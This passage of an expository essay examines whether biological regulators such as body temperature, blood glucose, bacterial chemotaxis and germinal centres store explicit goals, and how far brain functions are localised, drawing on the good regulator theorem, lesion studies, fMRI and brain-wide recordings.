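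The physiologist Romanovsky (2007) rejects this picture in *Thermoregulation*. In his account, each response to heat or cold, such as shivering, burning fat for heat, widening the skin's blood vessels or moving somewhere warmer, has its own nerve loop from sensors to whatever carries it out. Each loop is triggered by its own combination of skin and core temperatures. When the temperature crosses a sensory neuron's threshold, the neuron fires and the signal passes along the loop, so no network has to calculate an average temperature or compare it with anything. The responses still work together because they all depend on the same body temperature. For example, if burning fat warms the body, the temperature moves further from the point at which shivering would begin.

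Romanovsky's best evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. When rats go into shock from a bacterial toxin, the brain temperature at which they start generating extra heat falls by about 2 °C, while the temperature at which the blood vessels in their tails widen falls by at most a few tenths of a degree. A change in one shared set point should have moved both. Physiologists have also never found the coordinating network that the older account requires. Damage to the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus most important for the automatic responses, does not stop rats from seeking warmth or cold. Romanovsky warns that most of this evidence comes from rats and that the combinations of temperatures that trigger a response probably differ between species.

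We would also expect separate loops if evolution added the responses one at a time. Each new response could work alongside the existing ones without new connections between them, as long as its threshold was suitable.

Mo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Metabolic Signal Linking Neural and Endocrine Circuits*, still describe the preoptic area as a functional "comparator" that turns deviations in temperature into commands, although they add that the activation thresholds of its neurons remain poorly defined. Some evidence also suggests more central control than Romanovsky proposed. According to Nagoya University's *Researchers identified "master neurons" for body temperature regulation*, one group of preoptic neurons in rats can push body temperature both up and down. Heat activates these neurons, and a fever-causing chemical inhibits them. This makes it less plausible that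 the loops are fully independent. But neurons that respond to heat carry information about the current temperature, and they could control the responses without holding any record of the correct temperature.

### A stable temperature that nothing stores

A toy model shows how separate responses can hold a temperature that is stored nowhere. Suppose that a body at temperature T, somewhere between 35 and 38 °C, produces and loses heat at these rates, in arbitrary units:

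Heat production = 10 × (38 − T)

Heat loss = 5 × (T − 35)

The temperature stops changing when the two are equal. Then 380 − 10T = 5T − 175, which gives T = 37. Below 37 the body gains heat, and above 37 it loses heat:

| Temperature | Heat production | Heat loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| 37 °C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 38 °C | 0 | 15 | −15 |

The number 37 appears in neither rule, yet the net gain at any temperature equals 15 × (37 − T). A thermostat that stored 37 and responded in proportion to the error could follow the same equation, so someone who only watched the temperature recover from disturbances could not tell the two systems apart.

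We could tell them apart by interfering with the mechanism. If we halve the strength of the heating response, from 10 to 5, the body settles at 36.5. Halving the strength of the thermostat's response would only slow the return to 37. If we raise the 38 in the heating rule to 39, the body settles at about 37.7. The final temperature depends on every number in the two rules, but none of those numbers represents it.

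The model contains two thresholds, 38 and 35. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a 2026 review, allows that each threshold can count as a set point for its own response. Acting alone, the heating response would warm the body to 38 and then stop, while the cooling response would bring it down to 35. When both act, the body keeps a temperature between the two. Romanovsky would call this temperature a "balance point", because "set point" makes people look for a stored value that may not exist.

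Engineers have built a similar system. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes an electronic device in which artificial temperature-sensitive neurons control a single response. The device holds a steady temperature that is determined by its components and not known in advance.

### Blood glucose and the cells that secrete insulin

Beta cells in the pancreas secrete insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose and makes the liver release less of it. They detect glucose by breaking it down, starting with an enzyme called glucokinase. The breakdown produces ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and ATP closes potassium channels in the cell's outer membrane. The resulting change in voltage across the membrane opens calcium channels. Calcium flows in and causes small packets of insulin to empty into the blood. Beta cells secrete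 little insulin when blood glucose is below about 5 millimoles per litre, and much more as it rises above that. When glucose falls too low, other cells in the pancreas release glucagon, which makes the liver release glucose.

No step in this sequence compares the glucose level with a separate record of the right level. The nearest thing to a set point is the enzyme glucokinase, which works slowly when glucose is low and speeds up as glucose rises through the range normally found in the body. People who inherit one faulty copy of its gene have a stable fasting glucose that is too high, usually between 5.5 and 8 millimoles per litre. Some other mutations make the enzyme overactive and keep glucose too low. Changing this one component therefore changes the level at which the whole system holds glucose steady.

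But a faulty sensor can have the same effect as a new target. If a thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees too low, the thermostat will keep the house two degrees too warm, even with its setting unchanged. Glucokinase is part of how the beta cell measures glucose, so the mutations are more like a misreading thermometer than a different setting. Changing a part can change the outcome even if the part does not represent that outcome, as with the strength of the heating response in the toy model.

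### How bacteria return to their baseline

A bacterium has no organs, but the system that controls its swimming is one of the best-understood regulators in biology. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It measures how the concentration of food changes as it swims, because it is too small to measure a useful difference between its two ends. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it.

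Active receptors on the cell's surface promote tumbling, and food molecules make these receptors less active. Even if the food remains, the tumbling rate soon returns to its baseline, because the cell attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active again. Without this adjustment, a bacterium in a rich but uniform broth would keep swimming almost without tumbling and could hardly detect any further improvement.

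Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed in 1997 that the return to baseline is exact because of how two enzymes handle the tags. One adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, while the other removes them only from active receptors, at a rate of *b* times the receptor activity *A*. In simplified form, the number of tags *m* changes as follows:

dm/dt = r − bA

The number of tags stops changing only when A = r/b, however much food there is. Suppose r is 1 and b is 2, so the baseline activity is 0.5. If food lowers the activity to 0.1, the cell adds tags at a rate of 1 and removes them at a rate of 0.2, so tags accumulate and raise the activity back to 0.5. The number of tags reflects the running total of the difference between current and baseline activity. Engineers call this *integral feedback*, and in 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues showed that the model has this form. They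 argued that a system needs integral feedback to return exactly to its baseline regardless of the details of its parts. Experiments by Barkai, Leibler and their colleagues in 1999 supported the prediction. When they altered the amounts of the proteins involved, the baseline tumbling rate and the time taken to return to it changed considerably, but the return remained precise.

The tags serve as a short memory of the food concentration over the last few seconds, which the receptors in effect compare with the current concentration. On a generous reading, the ratio r/b is a set point for tumbling, since changing either enzyme changes the baseline. But the bacterium gets to food without any part of it representing food as the outcome to reach.

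### What the theorems about regulators guarantee

If successful regulation required an internal model, a steady body temperature or an exact return to baseline would be evidence of explicit structure inside the organism. Two results from the 1970s seem to show that it does. The better known is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival.

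In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the state of the world and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They assume that each state has a fixed probability and that the regulator's action can depend on the state. They count regulation as successful when the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, is as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action in the same state. This mapping from states to actions makes the regulator a "model" of the world.

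For example, the weather outside a greenhouse may be cold, mild or hot, and the heater can be on high, on low or off. If high heat in cold weather, low heat in mild weather and no heat in hot weather all bring the greenhouse to 20 °C, a regulator that follows this rule makes the entropy zero. The theorem's proof shows why mixing outcomes cannot lower the entropy. Suppose that in mild weather the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another, and that across all weather the two outcomes occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time. If it produced the more common outcome more often in mild weather, the overall shares could change to 70 and 30 per cent, which would lower the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The best regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within one state of the world. If several actions lead to the same outcome, it can use just one of them.

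The example also shows how little the theorem guarantees:

- A regulator with two identical heaters could choose between them at random and do equally well. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex", so the theorem does not cover every good regulator.
- If the greenhouse stays at 20 °C whatever the weather, a regulator that always does nothing also has a mapping from states to actions, and so counts as a model.
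- A regulator that reliably heats the greenhouse to 50 °C and kills the plants has an entropy of zero too. The measure rewards constancy, and no goal appears in it.

Even a useful mapping can be a simple physical link, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Sensors in its skin trigger heat production before its blood cools, so its temperature rises without first falling. This is better than waiting for its temperature to drop, but a nerve connecting the skin to a heating response could produce it.

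*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions complaints that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that the proof does not clearly establish its main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker meaning of "model". An observer first chooses a set of good states. The system regulates successfully if some range of states lies inside the good set and the system never leaves that range after entering it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs update consistently as new input arrives. Virgo and colleagues stress that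 both the beliefs and the goal depend partly on the observer. For an organism, the good set might represent a biologist's hypothesis about its evolutionary history.

Their theorem applies even to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, because the beliefs an observer would attribute to her change in detail as she gathers clues and eliminates suspects. Many organisms lie between the two. The theorem holds for all of these cases, so it can't be used to determine where a particular organism lies.

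The other result, the *internal model principle* of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, requires more structure inside the regulator but needs stronger assumptions. In its original form, the system is linear, meaning that its responses add up in proportion to their causes. The controller receives the error as an input, and the disturbances come from a known type of process, such as constant pushes or regular waves. If the controller removes the error completely in the long run, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. For a constant disturbance, it needs only something that accumulates the error over time. For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* lists further conditions of smoothness and stability under which engineers can construct a regulator with an internal model, but this does not show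 that every successful regulator has one.

The methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors are an accumulator of this kind. The toy model of body temperature has no accumulator, and it does not remove errors completely. If a warm room adds 3 units of heat, the body settles at 37.2 °C. So even where the principle applies, it may guarantee only a quantity that builds up and drains away. It assumes an error signal, but it does not require the regulator to represent the outcome or search for a way to reach it.

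### The search for better antibodies

The immune system does search. An infection leads to the formation of *germinal centres*, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen in which B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, compete with one another. Each B cell carries its own version of an antibody on its surface. One cycle of the competition goes roughly like this:

1. A B cell divides in the germinal centre's dark zone, and an enzyme damages its antibody genes as it does so. Faulty repair leaves about one mutation per thousand DNA bases per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The stretches of the two genes that shape the binding site are about 700 bases long in total, so each daughter cell gains 0.7 mutations on average, and about half gain none. After two divisions there are four cells, with an average of 1.4 mutations each.
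2. The cells move to the light zone, where other cells hold fragments of the virus or bacterium, known as antigen. B cells whose antibodies bind more strongly pull off more of it.
3. Each B cell digests what it has captured and displays the pieces. Helper T cells give survival signals mainly to the B cells that display the most, and there is not enough help for all of them.
4. B cells that receive no help soon die. In mice, up to half of the B cells in a germinal centre die every six hours. The successful ones return to the dark zone, where those that received more help divide more times before the next test.

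Over several weeks, the average binding strength of the antibodies can increase a hundredfold or more. The mutation rate may also depend on binding strength. Julia Merkenschlager and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in mice, B cells with strongly binding antibodies divide more but mutate less per division. This protects good antibodies, since a random mutation is more likely to damage one than to improve it.

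Germinal centres therefore carry out a search. It is harder to decide whether the binding test counts as a represented goal. The antigen is separate from the B cells, and replacing it redirects the search, as happens when a person receives a new vaccine. The body can also retain fragments of antigen for months after an infection ends, so the fragments stand in for a pathogen that is no longer there. In this respect they resemble a photograph that a program uses to search for matching images.

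However, the fragments represent what to bind, and nothing represents the outcome of binding it well. B cells that bind more strongly win because they capture more antigen and so receive more help from T cells. The germinal centre stores no required binding strength, and a cell that would survive among weak competitors may die among strong ones. Replacing the antigen changes what the antibodies bind, but selecting for moderate binding, or for how well antibodies stop an infection, would require different cellular machinery. Binding strength is also only a correlate of protection, since an antibody may bind strongly to part of a virus without harming the virus. A germinal centre is therefore better classified as a search without a represented goal, although it comes closer to having one than natural selection does.

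Immunologists discovered this search by following cells and reading their mutated genes. Lymph nodes are as anatomically distinct as livers, but a person could know that, and know that they help fight infection, without suspecting that anything inside them generates and tests variants.

### Guidance from outside the organism

Many biological systems reach an endpoint without storing it, and the biologist Daniel McShea thinks that what keeps them on course is often outside them. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) describe two features of goal-directed behaviour. *Persistence* is the ability to return to a path after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points. They explain both by a large *field* that surrounds the smaller thing it guides. A bacterium that drifts off course is still inside the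 food gradient, which can redirect it from wherever it is. A sunflower contains the machinery that turns its head, but it has to get information about the sun's position from the light.

McShea and Babcock call guidance "external" when it comes from outside the thing being guided, even if it comes from inside the organism. In a fruit fly embryo, chemical gradients determine which part of the body cells form. These gradients are outside each cell but inside the embryo. For the bacterium and the sunflower, McShea and Babcock place the guidance in the environment.

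In *Teleology*, Duke University's online summary of his work, McShea points out that natural selection explains where goal-directed mechanisms came from but does not direct a bacterium while it swims. Something else must guide the bacterium from moment to moment.

One objection is that the account, like Flint's definition, includes too much. McShea and Babcock accept that a ball in a bowl, with gravity as its field, is goal-directed, and so is a hurricane. They reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how many levels of guided things a system contains, so a ball has very little and a beetle has much more. Philosophers of the organisational school would exclude the ball, because they require a goal-directed system to maintain and regenerate its own parts.

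A more serious problem is that a field does not determine what an organism does in it. Shoots grow towards light and roots generally grow away from it, even when the same light reaches both, so the plant's own machinery determines which way each one grows. McShea and Babcock's example of the dung beetle has the same problem. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, to escape thieves, and uses the Milky Way to stay on course. But different beetles leave the same pile in different directions under the same sky. A beetle can use the Milky Way to detect that it has turned, but it must retain its chosen heading in some form to know which way to turn back.

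The account is least convincing when nothing in the surroundings marks the goal. McShea and Babcock describe someone who imagines a yard without pine cones and goes out to clear it, returning to the job after interruptions. They grant that this kind of wanting seems to involve explicit representations of the future. McShea suggests, while acknowledging that he is speculating, that a want is itself a large field in the brain that directs smaller processes of thought. Even if he is right, what he calls a field would be inside the person and might well be a represented goal.

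### Where the cases fall

We can now place these cases in the grid that separates represented goals from search. Glucose is the least certain entry among the regulators, because changing glucokinase shifts the level that the body defends. Body temperature appears twice because its place depends on which account of it is correct.

| Case | What it senses | What it compares | What acts | Is a target stored? | Place in the grid |
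|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body temperature, single thermostat | Skin and core temperatures | Their average with a set point | Muscles, fat, blood vessels, behaviour | Yes, about 37 °C | Represented goal, no search |
| Body temperature, separate loops | Skin and core temperatures | Local temperatures with each loop's threshold | The same, each through its own loop | Only separate thresholds | Neither |
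| Blood glucose | The rate at which beta cells break down glucose | Nothing separate from the sensing | Insulin and glucagon | No, though the sensor's properties set the level | Neither |
| Bacterial chemotaxis | Food molecules at the receptors | The present with the last few seconds | Motors that cause tumbling | No target for food | Neither |
| Germinal centre | Antigen that each B cell captures | B cells with one another | Helper T cells, cell death and division | Antigen, but no desired strength of binding | Search, no represented goal |
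| Sunflower | Light | Light on different sides | Growth of the stem | No | Neither |
| Dung beetle keeping a straight course | The Milky Way | Current heading with chosen heading | Legs | Probably, the heading | Represented goal, no search |
| Ball in a bowl | Nothing | Nothing | Gravity | No | Neither |

The pancreas and the lymph node are both separate organs with understandable functions, but only the lymph node carries out a search. The dung beetle's heading is the most plausible represented goal in the table, and it is represented in the brain. The circuits for hunger and salt appetite are also in the brain.

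## How separate the functions of brain regions are

People who cite organs as evidence that evolution produces explicit goals often count brain regions as organs. The comparison is more than two centuries old. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* describes how Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, into 27 organs for faculties such as wit and love of offspring, and linked them to bumps on the head. Marie Jean Pierre Flourens held instead that every area contributes to every kind of function. Neuroscientists have abandoned both extremes, but they still disagree about how many regions have only one function and whether evolution or experience gave them that function.

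### Evidence from brain damage

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say only "tan" and had damage to his left frontal lobe. According to *Functional Specificity in the Human Brain*, a lecture from CBMM, an MIT research centre, Broca's claim made the localisation of brain functions a respectable subject for debate.

A case like this shows that speech depends on something in the damaged area, but not that the area is only for speech. The lost ability may have been the harder one. Suppose a single system recognises both faces and objects, and that recognising faces takes 80 per cent of its capacity while recognising objects takes 50. A patient with 60 per cent left will recognise objects but not faces, even though no separate face system exists. However, damage to this system could not destroy object recognition and spare face recognition.

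Psychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which two patients have opposite patterns of loss. Damage to one system with a single capacity cannot produce both patterns. One of the clearest examples comes from face recognition. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described C.K., who had trouble recognising common objects after a head injury but recognised upright faces as well as healthy people did. When he looked at paintings of faces made out of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but missed the vegetables. Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington had described the opposite pattern in 1993 in W.J., who could no longer recognise people by their faces after a stroke, but took up sheep farming and learned to tell his sheep apart.

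Even so, a double dissociation does not prove that the brain has two modules. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that linked written words to their meanings. Damage to some connections affected abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to others had the reverse effect, although the network had no separate part for either kind of word. Real injuries are also harder to interpret than simulated ones. They rarely follow the borders of a region, they may cut fibres that only pass through it, and other regions may take over some of the lost functions.

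### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of reasoning on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the chip in the Atari games console, treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removal had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped one or two games for the other 385.

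The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which any program can use. A transistor looks specific to one game when only that game happens to use it, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would generalise to other games.

The experiment shows that a researcher can find a part that a behaviour depends on and still be wrong about what the part does. Similarly, a brain area that seems to be for faces might carry out a more general operation that recognising faces requires more often than recognising other things does. The experiment gives no reason to doubt that brains are modular, because the chip itself has modules, including an arithmetic unit and registers that store numbers. Jonas and Kording accept that larger lesions, such as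 removing a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but do not think this would amount to understanding the system.

### The face area

Brain imaging lets researchers look for specialised regions in healthy people. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change when neurons become more active. It divides the brain into small cubes, often about two millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers compare the signal in each cube under two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at objects.

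In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used this comparison to find a region in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to common objects. They found it in 12 of 15 people. Researchers have since reported similar regions for places, bodies and written words. *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* explains that, to be called selective, such a region should respond at least twice as strongly to its preferred category as to any other. This is the usual standard, and it comes from recordings of single neurons.

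A region can look selective by chance if researchers choose the cubes of brain tissue with the largest difference in response and then report that same difference. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, avoided this by choosing cubes in one part of the data and measuring their responses in another. Their 20 participants watched videos of faces, places, bodies, objects or letter strings while listening to stories, nonsense words, scrambled speech or arithmetic problems. Each kind of video appeared equally often with each kind of sound, and participants answered questions only about the sounds. The regions still responded selectively to their preferred category in the separate data, so the face area, for example, responds to faces even when a person is doing a task about sounds.

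Electrical stimulation can show that a region's activity contributes to perception, which imaging cannot. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a small current through electrodes on the face-selective part of a patient's fusiform gyrus. The patient, who had the electrodes because of epilepsy, said that the face of the man in front of him had changed shape, while other things looked the same. In a 2017 study, stimulation made another patient see a face on a box. Current can spread along nerve fibres to distant regions, so these experiments do not prove that the fusiform gyrus alone produced the effects. But the results agree with the imaging and with the pattern of loss in patients such as W.J.

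The face area is less self-contained than its name suggests. *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity* reports up to six face-selective regions in each hemisphere. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, researchers showed people human faces and objects that happened to look like faces. A computer could tell the two apart using activity in the face areas, in an object area, or in a place area. This does not show that people use the place area to recognise faces, because a region can contain information that later stages of processing don't use.

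Researchers also disagree about what the face area computes. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found in 2000 that it responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts, which suggests that it may distinguish similar things that a person knows well. People find faces unusually hard to recognise upside down, and an early study supported this account by finding that dog experts had the same difficulty with dogs. *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes that a later study failed to replicate this. C.K.'s case also counts against the broadest version of the expertise account, because he could no longer recognise objects he had known all his life but could still recognise faces.

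### The language network

Language involves several regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, which together qualify as a module even though they are not all next to one another. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* tested this by first identifying the network from *functional connectivity*, the tendency of distant places in the brain to rise and fall in activity together. The network responded more to meaningful sentences than to nonsense, while neighbouring networks responded very little or became less active. The result was the same in two further groups of participants. The evidence that the network is a module therefore came from a different measurement than the evidence that it is specialised.

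Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, tested whether the selective response to sentences depends on what people are doing with them. Fifty-two people read 12-word sentences and lists of nonsense words. In some versions they only had to press a button afterwards, while in others they had to remember a word, answer a question about the meaning or judge whether the content was positive. In every version, the same brain areas responded more strongly to sentences than to nonsense words, although questions about meaning raised the response to sentences somewhat.

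Gao and colleagues compared these regions with the *multiple demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal regions active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The multiple demand network responded to both sentences and nonsense whenever people had a task to do. Its activity was more informative about which task a person was doing, while the language network's activity was more informative about what the person was reading.

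Patients provide the causal evidence here too. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe language loss. The men could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. Other patients lose the ability to calculate but still speak normally. Arithmetic and grammar both depend on the order of symbols, so they would be good candidates for sharing a single system.

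### Neural reuse and the problem of averaging

The strongest general argument against specialised regions comes from Michael Anderson's theory of *neural reuse* (2010). Anderson thinks evolution and learning usually build new abilities by combining existing circuits in new ways, and that each circuit keeps its old uses. He collected the results of 1,469 imaging experiments in 11 areas of psychology, including vision, language, memory and emotion. A typical large region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 areas. Anderson also argued that more recent abilities should draw on more widely scattered regions, because evolution had more existing circuits to choose from by then, and language fits this prediction.

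Even areas with well-known functions can turn out to have others. iCog's philosophical essay *Functional localisation* gives the example of MT, a visual area that neuroscientists associate with motion but that also represents depth, including the depth of stationary objects. The essay recommends listing an area's functions and the contexts in which it performs them, and treating the list as incomplete.

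Defenders of localisation reply that Anderson's evidence comes from averages over groups of people. Marvi and colleagues point out that specialised regions lie in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, but that their exact position varies considerably. Suppose each person has a language region next to a general-purpose region, and the boundary lies a centimetre further forward in some people than in others. A point near the average boundary will be in the language region in about half the group and in the general-purpose region in the rest. The group average will then show a single area that combines the responses of both regions, even though no individual has such an area.

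Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2012 that Broca's area contains a part that responds selectively to language and, right beside it, a part that responds to many difficult tasks. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* describes a similar arrangement across the side of the prefrontal cortex, where small patches of different networks alternate.

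The reply weakens the evidence from averages, but it doesn't refute the whole theory. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of task even when researchers locate it in each person separately. Kanwisher claims in *Functional specificity in the human brain* that "at least a few" aspects of thought have highly specialised regions, which is compatible with reuse in much of the rest of the cortex. Reuse is also compatible with stable functions. A chip's arithmetic unit is used in every game the chip can run, but it does the same kind of work each time. A brain region that takes part in nine kinds of task might also perform a single operation, although neuroscientists can rarely say what it is.

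### A map of activity across the mouse brain

Most recordings of single neurons come from regions that researchers already suspected of doing something relevant, which makes specialisation look stronger than it is. To avoid this, a consortium of 12 laboratories recorded from nearly the whole mouse brain during one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 139 mice and 279 brain areas, which make up 95 per cent of the mouse brain by volume, according to the International Brain Laboratory (2025). The consortium detected signals from 621,733 neurons or small clusters, of which 75,708 were clear enough to count as single neurons.

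In each trial a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct turns earned a drop of water, and mistakes led to a burst of noise and a pause. The pattern was sometimes so faint that the mouse had to guess, and for long stretches of trials it was more likely to appear on one side. The mice learned to use their expectation about the side, called a *prior*. A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), is about this prior.

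The researchers used several methods because each has a different weakness. One method, decoding, trains a program to predict something about a trial from a region's activity. But the mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials, so the program could predict the side of the pattern about four times in five from a region that carried only the mouse's choice. A second method avoids this problem by comparing trials that differ, for example, in the side of the pattern but not in the choice or the expectation. However, it examines neurons one at a time and can miss weak signals that many neurons share. The table gives shares of neurons for some variables and shares of regions for others, and the two are not comparable.

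| What varied | How widely activity reflected it | Where it was strongest or earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% even in visual areas | Visual thalamus and visual cortex |
| Expectation about the side | 20–30% of the brain | Includes early stages of vision |
| Choice, just before movement | 4% of neurons | Hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum |
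| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 regions (81%) | Strong in the hindbrain, but widespread |
| Reward or error | Nearly all regions | Thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain |

Visual signals were the most localised. The signal about the pattern reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, and appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 or more. The low share of neurons that responded to the pattern may partly reflect the method, since many of the recorded neurons may respond to other parts of the visual field. By contrast, signals about the coming choice appeared in regions from the cortex to the brainstem. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces a given behaviour.

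That conclusion goes further than recordings alone can support, because a region's activity may reflect a decision that other regions made. Long Ding, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, says in The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once* that the information is present everywhere but that the map does not show where the brain uses it. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that some choice signals may be copies of commands to the muscles. They also suspect that much of the apparent response to reward comes from licking up the water, because activity across the brain rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the licks.

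Localised and widespread signals can coexist in the same task. In Science Media Centre Spain's *First "Complete" Map of Brain Activity in Mice Revealed* (2025), the neuroscientist Juan Lerma interprets the map as showing more distinct areas for sensory processing and many areas for decisions. Silencing a region can show whether the brain needs it. In earlier experiments, researchers silenced some regions with strong decision signals, and the animals' behaviour hardly changed.

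### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Some individual neurons also have more than one function. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in mice that had to tell tones apart while the rewards for the two answers changed. They could identify the sound from activity in the auditory cortex, whatever reward the mice expected, and the choice from activity in a motor area. But neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex responded to the sum of the expected reward and the choice.

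As a simple case, suppose that one such neuron responds with a strength of *r* + *c* and another with *r* − *c*, where *r* is the expected reward and *c* is the choice (1 for right, −1 for left). If the first neuron's response is 2, the mouse may expect a reward of 3 and be going left, or expect a reward of 1 and be going right. The second neuron's response distinguishes these cases, since it is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. In general, half the sum of the two responses is *r*, and half the difference (first minus second) is *c*.

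A group of neurons can therefore keep two quantities distinct even if no single neuron in it does. This matters for the argument from organs because examples like the heart and liver make it easy to confuse separate representations with separate anatomical parts. A brain might contain information about a reward that other circuits can use independently of other information, even if it has no anatomically distinct reward region. Failing to find separate parts would then be only weak evidence that the brain lacks separate representations.

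### What learning contributes

Some of the widespread activity in these experiments comes from training. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, trained mice to report changes in an ambiguous image, a task mice did not evolve to perform. They found that small groups of neurons in most brain areas added up the visual evidence over time, but only after the mice had learned the task.

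The region for written words is the clearest case of a specialised function that natural selection cannot have selected for. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. Yet readers have a small region in the left fusiform area, in about the same place from person to person, that responds selectively to written words. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned as adults. The region's response to written words increased with reading ability, and people who had learned as adults also showed it.

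The word region's position is less arbitrary than its function. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The brain connections a child had at five predicted where the word region would later appear. Dehaene explains this by proposing that reading takes over a part of the visual system that was already suitable, for example because it was sensitive to fine shapes and linked to the language regions. The region has a causal role in reading, but reading is not its function in the selected-effect sense.

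The role of learning in the face area is less clear. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective regions. In 2020, however, Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues had people blind from birth feel 3D-printed faces and other objects. The faces produced a selective response in the fusiform gyrus, so humans do not need to see faces to develop one. Touch may have provided the experience instead, or inherited connections may prepare the region to respond to faces through any sense.

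### Rewired ferrets and blind people

More drastic changes show how much a region's inputs can determine what it does. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed a map of these angles, though the map was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

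In a later experiment the researchers rewired only one hemisphere. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound, showing the lights only to the normal hemisphere. When they then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could therefore use signals in the auditory cortex to see.

The visual cortex may take on other functions in people who are blind from birth or early childhood. It becomes active when they read Braille, and in some studies when they listen to sentences. One woman, blind from birth and an expert Braille reader, lost the ability to read it after strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, although she could still feel objects normally. This suggests that her visual cortex had become necessary for reading by touch.

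Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that many reports of this kind overstate the change. In their view, the cortex usually keeps its original type of processing, and altered experience strengthens existing connections. The ferret map fits either description, since the auditory cortex might process the unusual input in its usual way. Both sides can accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex could support vision even though it did not evolve for it.

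### Whether evolution can change one brain region at a time

Evolutionary psychologists often describe the mind as a collection of information-processing systems that natural selection kept because each solved a recurrent problem. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* describes this view. Some versions add that each system must have its own brain tissue under its own genetic control, because otherwise selection could not improve one ability without disturbing others.

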